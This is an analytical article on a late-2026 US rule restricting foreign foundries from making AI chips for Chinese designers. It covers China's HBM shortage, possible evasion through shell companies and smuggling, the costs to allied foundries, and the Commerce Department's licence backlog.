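Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million processors this year will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, with 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth instead of 4. The rest depend on the stockpile and smuggled HBM stacks.

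Even 240,000 may be too many. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei does not say where its HBM comes from. Prices also suggest a shortage. The Russian technology site CNews reported in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026) that Chinese companies raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months as memory became more expensive.

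This makes the closed route more valuable than its share of computing power suggests. The separate control on HBM does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A foundry or approved packaging company in Taiwan or South Korea could therefore add foreign HBM to a Chinese designer's chip, and the designer could import the two together. A designer that moves to SMIC loses its legal source of HBM as well as its foundry.

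It would then have to share CXMT's output with Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, plus everything from a smaller producer, XMC, which makes a tenth as much. If that supports 240,000 Huawei chips, the memory left for all other Chinese designers is enough for about

$$240{,}000 \times \frac{0.25}{0.75 + 0.10} \approx 71{,}000$$

chips with the same 96 gigabytes each. Designers that need less memory per chip could make more, and those willing to accept lower bandwidth could do without HBM, as Huawei has.

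China's HBM shortage should ease as CXMT expands production. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM output from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. An HBM wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished AI chip. The rule is therefore likely to reduce China's supply of AI chips most in 2027, when the stockpile is gone and Chinese HBM is still scarce.

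### Could designers game the transistor count?

Supporters of the change argue that the old attestations invited evasion, either by splitting a design into smaller dies or by ordering through shell companies. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closes loopholes China had exploited for years. The statement is about the rule as a whole and includes no evidence about foundries in particular.

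The January 2025 foundry rule already dealt with most of the first problem by counting all the logic dies in a package together. A designer could still split the work between separate packages and connect them on a circuit board or over a network.

Huawei has shown that joining many weaker chips can work. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend processors to reach about 300 petaflops, but uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware. Replacing one H200 with ten legal chips would increase power use even more. Closing the routes stops a Chinese designer from doing this with foreign-made chips, so the supporters have a point, but the extra power use already put the designer at a heavy disadvantage.

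The shell-company argument is stronger. The rule is reportedly meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies in third countries. A transistor count doesn't show who owns a chip designer, and the Sophgo case shows that one customer can order millions of dies before anyone notices where they are going.

But Sophgo was openly Chinese, while a shell company in Japan that hides its parent can still use both routes. The change therefore works best against designers that disclose who owns them, including those whose chips were legal.

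### What the rule costs

Critics are right that the rule catches phone and car chips, and no one has shown a security benefit from delaying a 16 nm car chip. The designer can ask BIS for a classification, or its foundry can ask for a licence, but this helps only if BIS decides within the life of the product.

Another complaint is that the rule sends business to SMIC. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2025 that export controls could lead to American technology being "designed out" of customers' products in favour of suppliers beyond US jurisdiction. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), from Chinese state media, makes a related case by listing advances made while US restrictions were tightening: CXMT had begun mass production of a new generation of memory, and Huawei expected its next Ascend processor three quarters ahead of schedule.

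In the short run, extra customers can't increase SMIC's output much if its advanced lines are already full. They may pay higher prices, which would help SMIC finance new lines, but money alone won't get it the machines that US controls block. SMIC was expanding long before November 2026, and Beijing was already pushing buyers towards domestic chips. The rule removes one more reason for Chinese designers to stay with TSMC, and some won't return even if BIS later relaxes it.

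The critics' case is stronger for older nodes. SMIC has made 14 nm chips for years and doesn't need its scarcest equipment to make them. If a Chinese car-chip designer moves there from TSMC's 16 nm process, SMIC gains steady revenue. The United States gains almost nothing, because the chip would not have been used to train AI models anyway.

Allied companies, especially Samsung's foundry, bear much of the cost. The association has asked Washington to coordinate its controls with the other main supplier countries to make them effective and keep competition fair. Coordination matters for this rule because BIS relies on foundries in Taiwan and South Korea to investigate their own customers, and the governments there hold many of the records the foundries need.

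### Can BIS process the applications?

At least 300 chips are reportedly waiting for a decision. If fewer than ten people review them, each has at least 30 to review. Clearing 300 in a year would take 25 decisions a month, or about three per person, assuming no new applications arrive.

Reviewing three applications a month may be difficult because reviewers have to check technical claims, may need to consult the Defense Department, and have other work. Reviews were already slow before the rule gave more companies a reason to apply.

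Other agencies' role in drafting the rule may have made this worse. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS, rather than the Treasury or the National Security Council, has to process the licences, along with the new applications from data centres and from buyers in five more countries.

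Delaying a licence decision on a powerful AI chip serves the rule's purpose nearly as well as refusing the licence. Delaying decisions on other chips does harm without a comparable benefit, and reviewing them takes time from the cases that deserve attention. Exempting small, single-die chips at 16/14 nm would probably help enforcement more than hurt it.

### The ways around that remain

Some Chinese companies will still try to obtain foreign-made AI chips. They can hide who owns a chip designer in a country the rule does not list, misdescribe a chip to a foundry, or persuade an approved company to put its name to somebody else's design. They can also stop designing chips and buy smuggled Nvidia processors, which are faster.

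The first three all depend on deceiving a foundry. The foundry is the best place to stop them, because only a few foundries can make these chips and they have a great deal to lose. But foundries lack information. Company registers often do not name the people who ultimately control a firm, so foundries and BIS would need help from governments in Tokyo, Taipei and elsewhere to identify who is behind a nominee shareholder.

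BIS also has incomplete information about foundries' customers. The quarterly reports introduced in January 2025 cover authorised designers, so they do not have to include orders from a front company in Japan that relies on a transistor count instead of authorised status. If foundries reported such customers too, BIS could look for a small company that orders large quantities from several foundries at once.

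Some evidence turns up only after the chips have shipped, as with the TSMC die in Huawei's processor. Regularly buying and opening AI chips sold in China would be cheap compared with the trade it might uncover, but by the time a chip is on sale, the foundry may have shipped hundreds of thousands.

Smuggling needs different methods, such as inspections of data centres and comparisons of trade records like the one for Malaysia. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted computing power, with anything from 10% to 80% being plausible. With a maximum fine of twice the value of the goods, a smuggler who faced that chance of being fined would expect to pay

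$$0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$$

times their value. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the original price, so the expected fine would take between half and all of the markup. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom the United States can arrest, and a shell company abroad may have nothing left to fine.

Renting chips abroad avoids moving them across China's border, but the rule already appears to have affected renting too. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gave up a contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia. At the same time, Alibaba was expanding its use of its own chips, which will be harder if it can no longer have them made abroad.

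A company that spreads its rentals among unconnected operators would be harder to spot, because each operator sees only its own share. ChinaTalk argues for "know your customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to identify who uses their chips and report it to the US government. Without such reports, BIS has to rely on what suppliers know about their customers' customers, and it can't tell whether a Chinese developer that cancels one contract has signed three smaller ones elsewhere.
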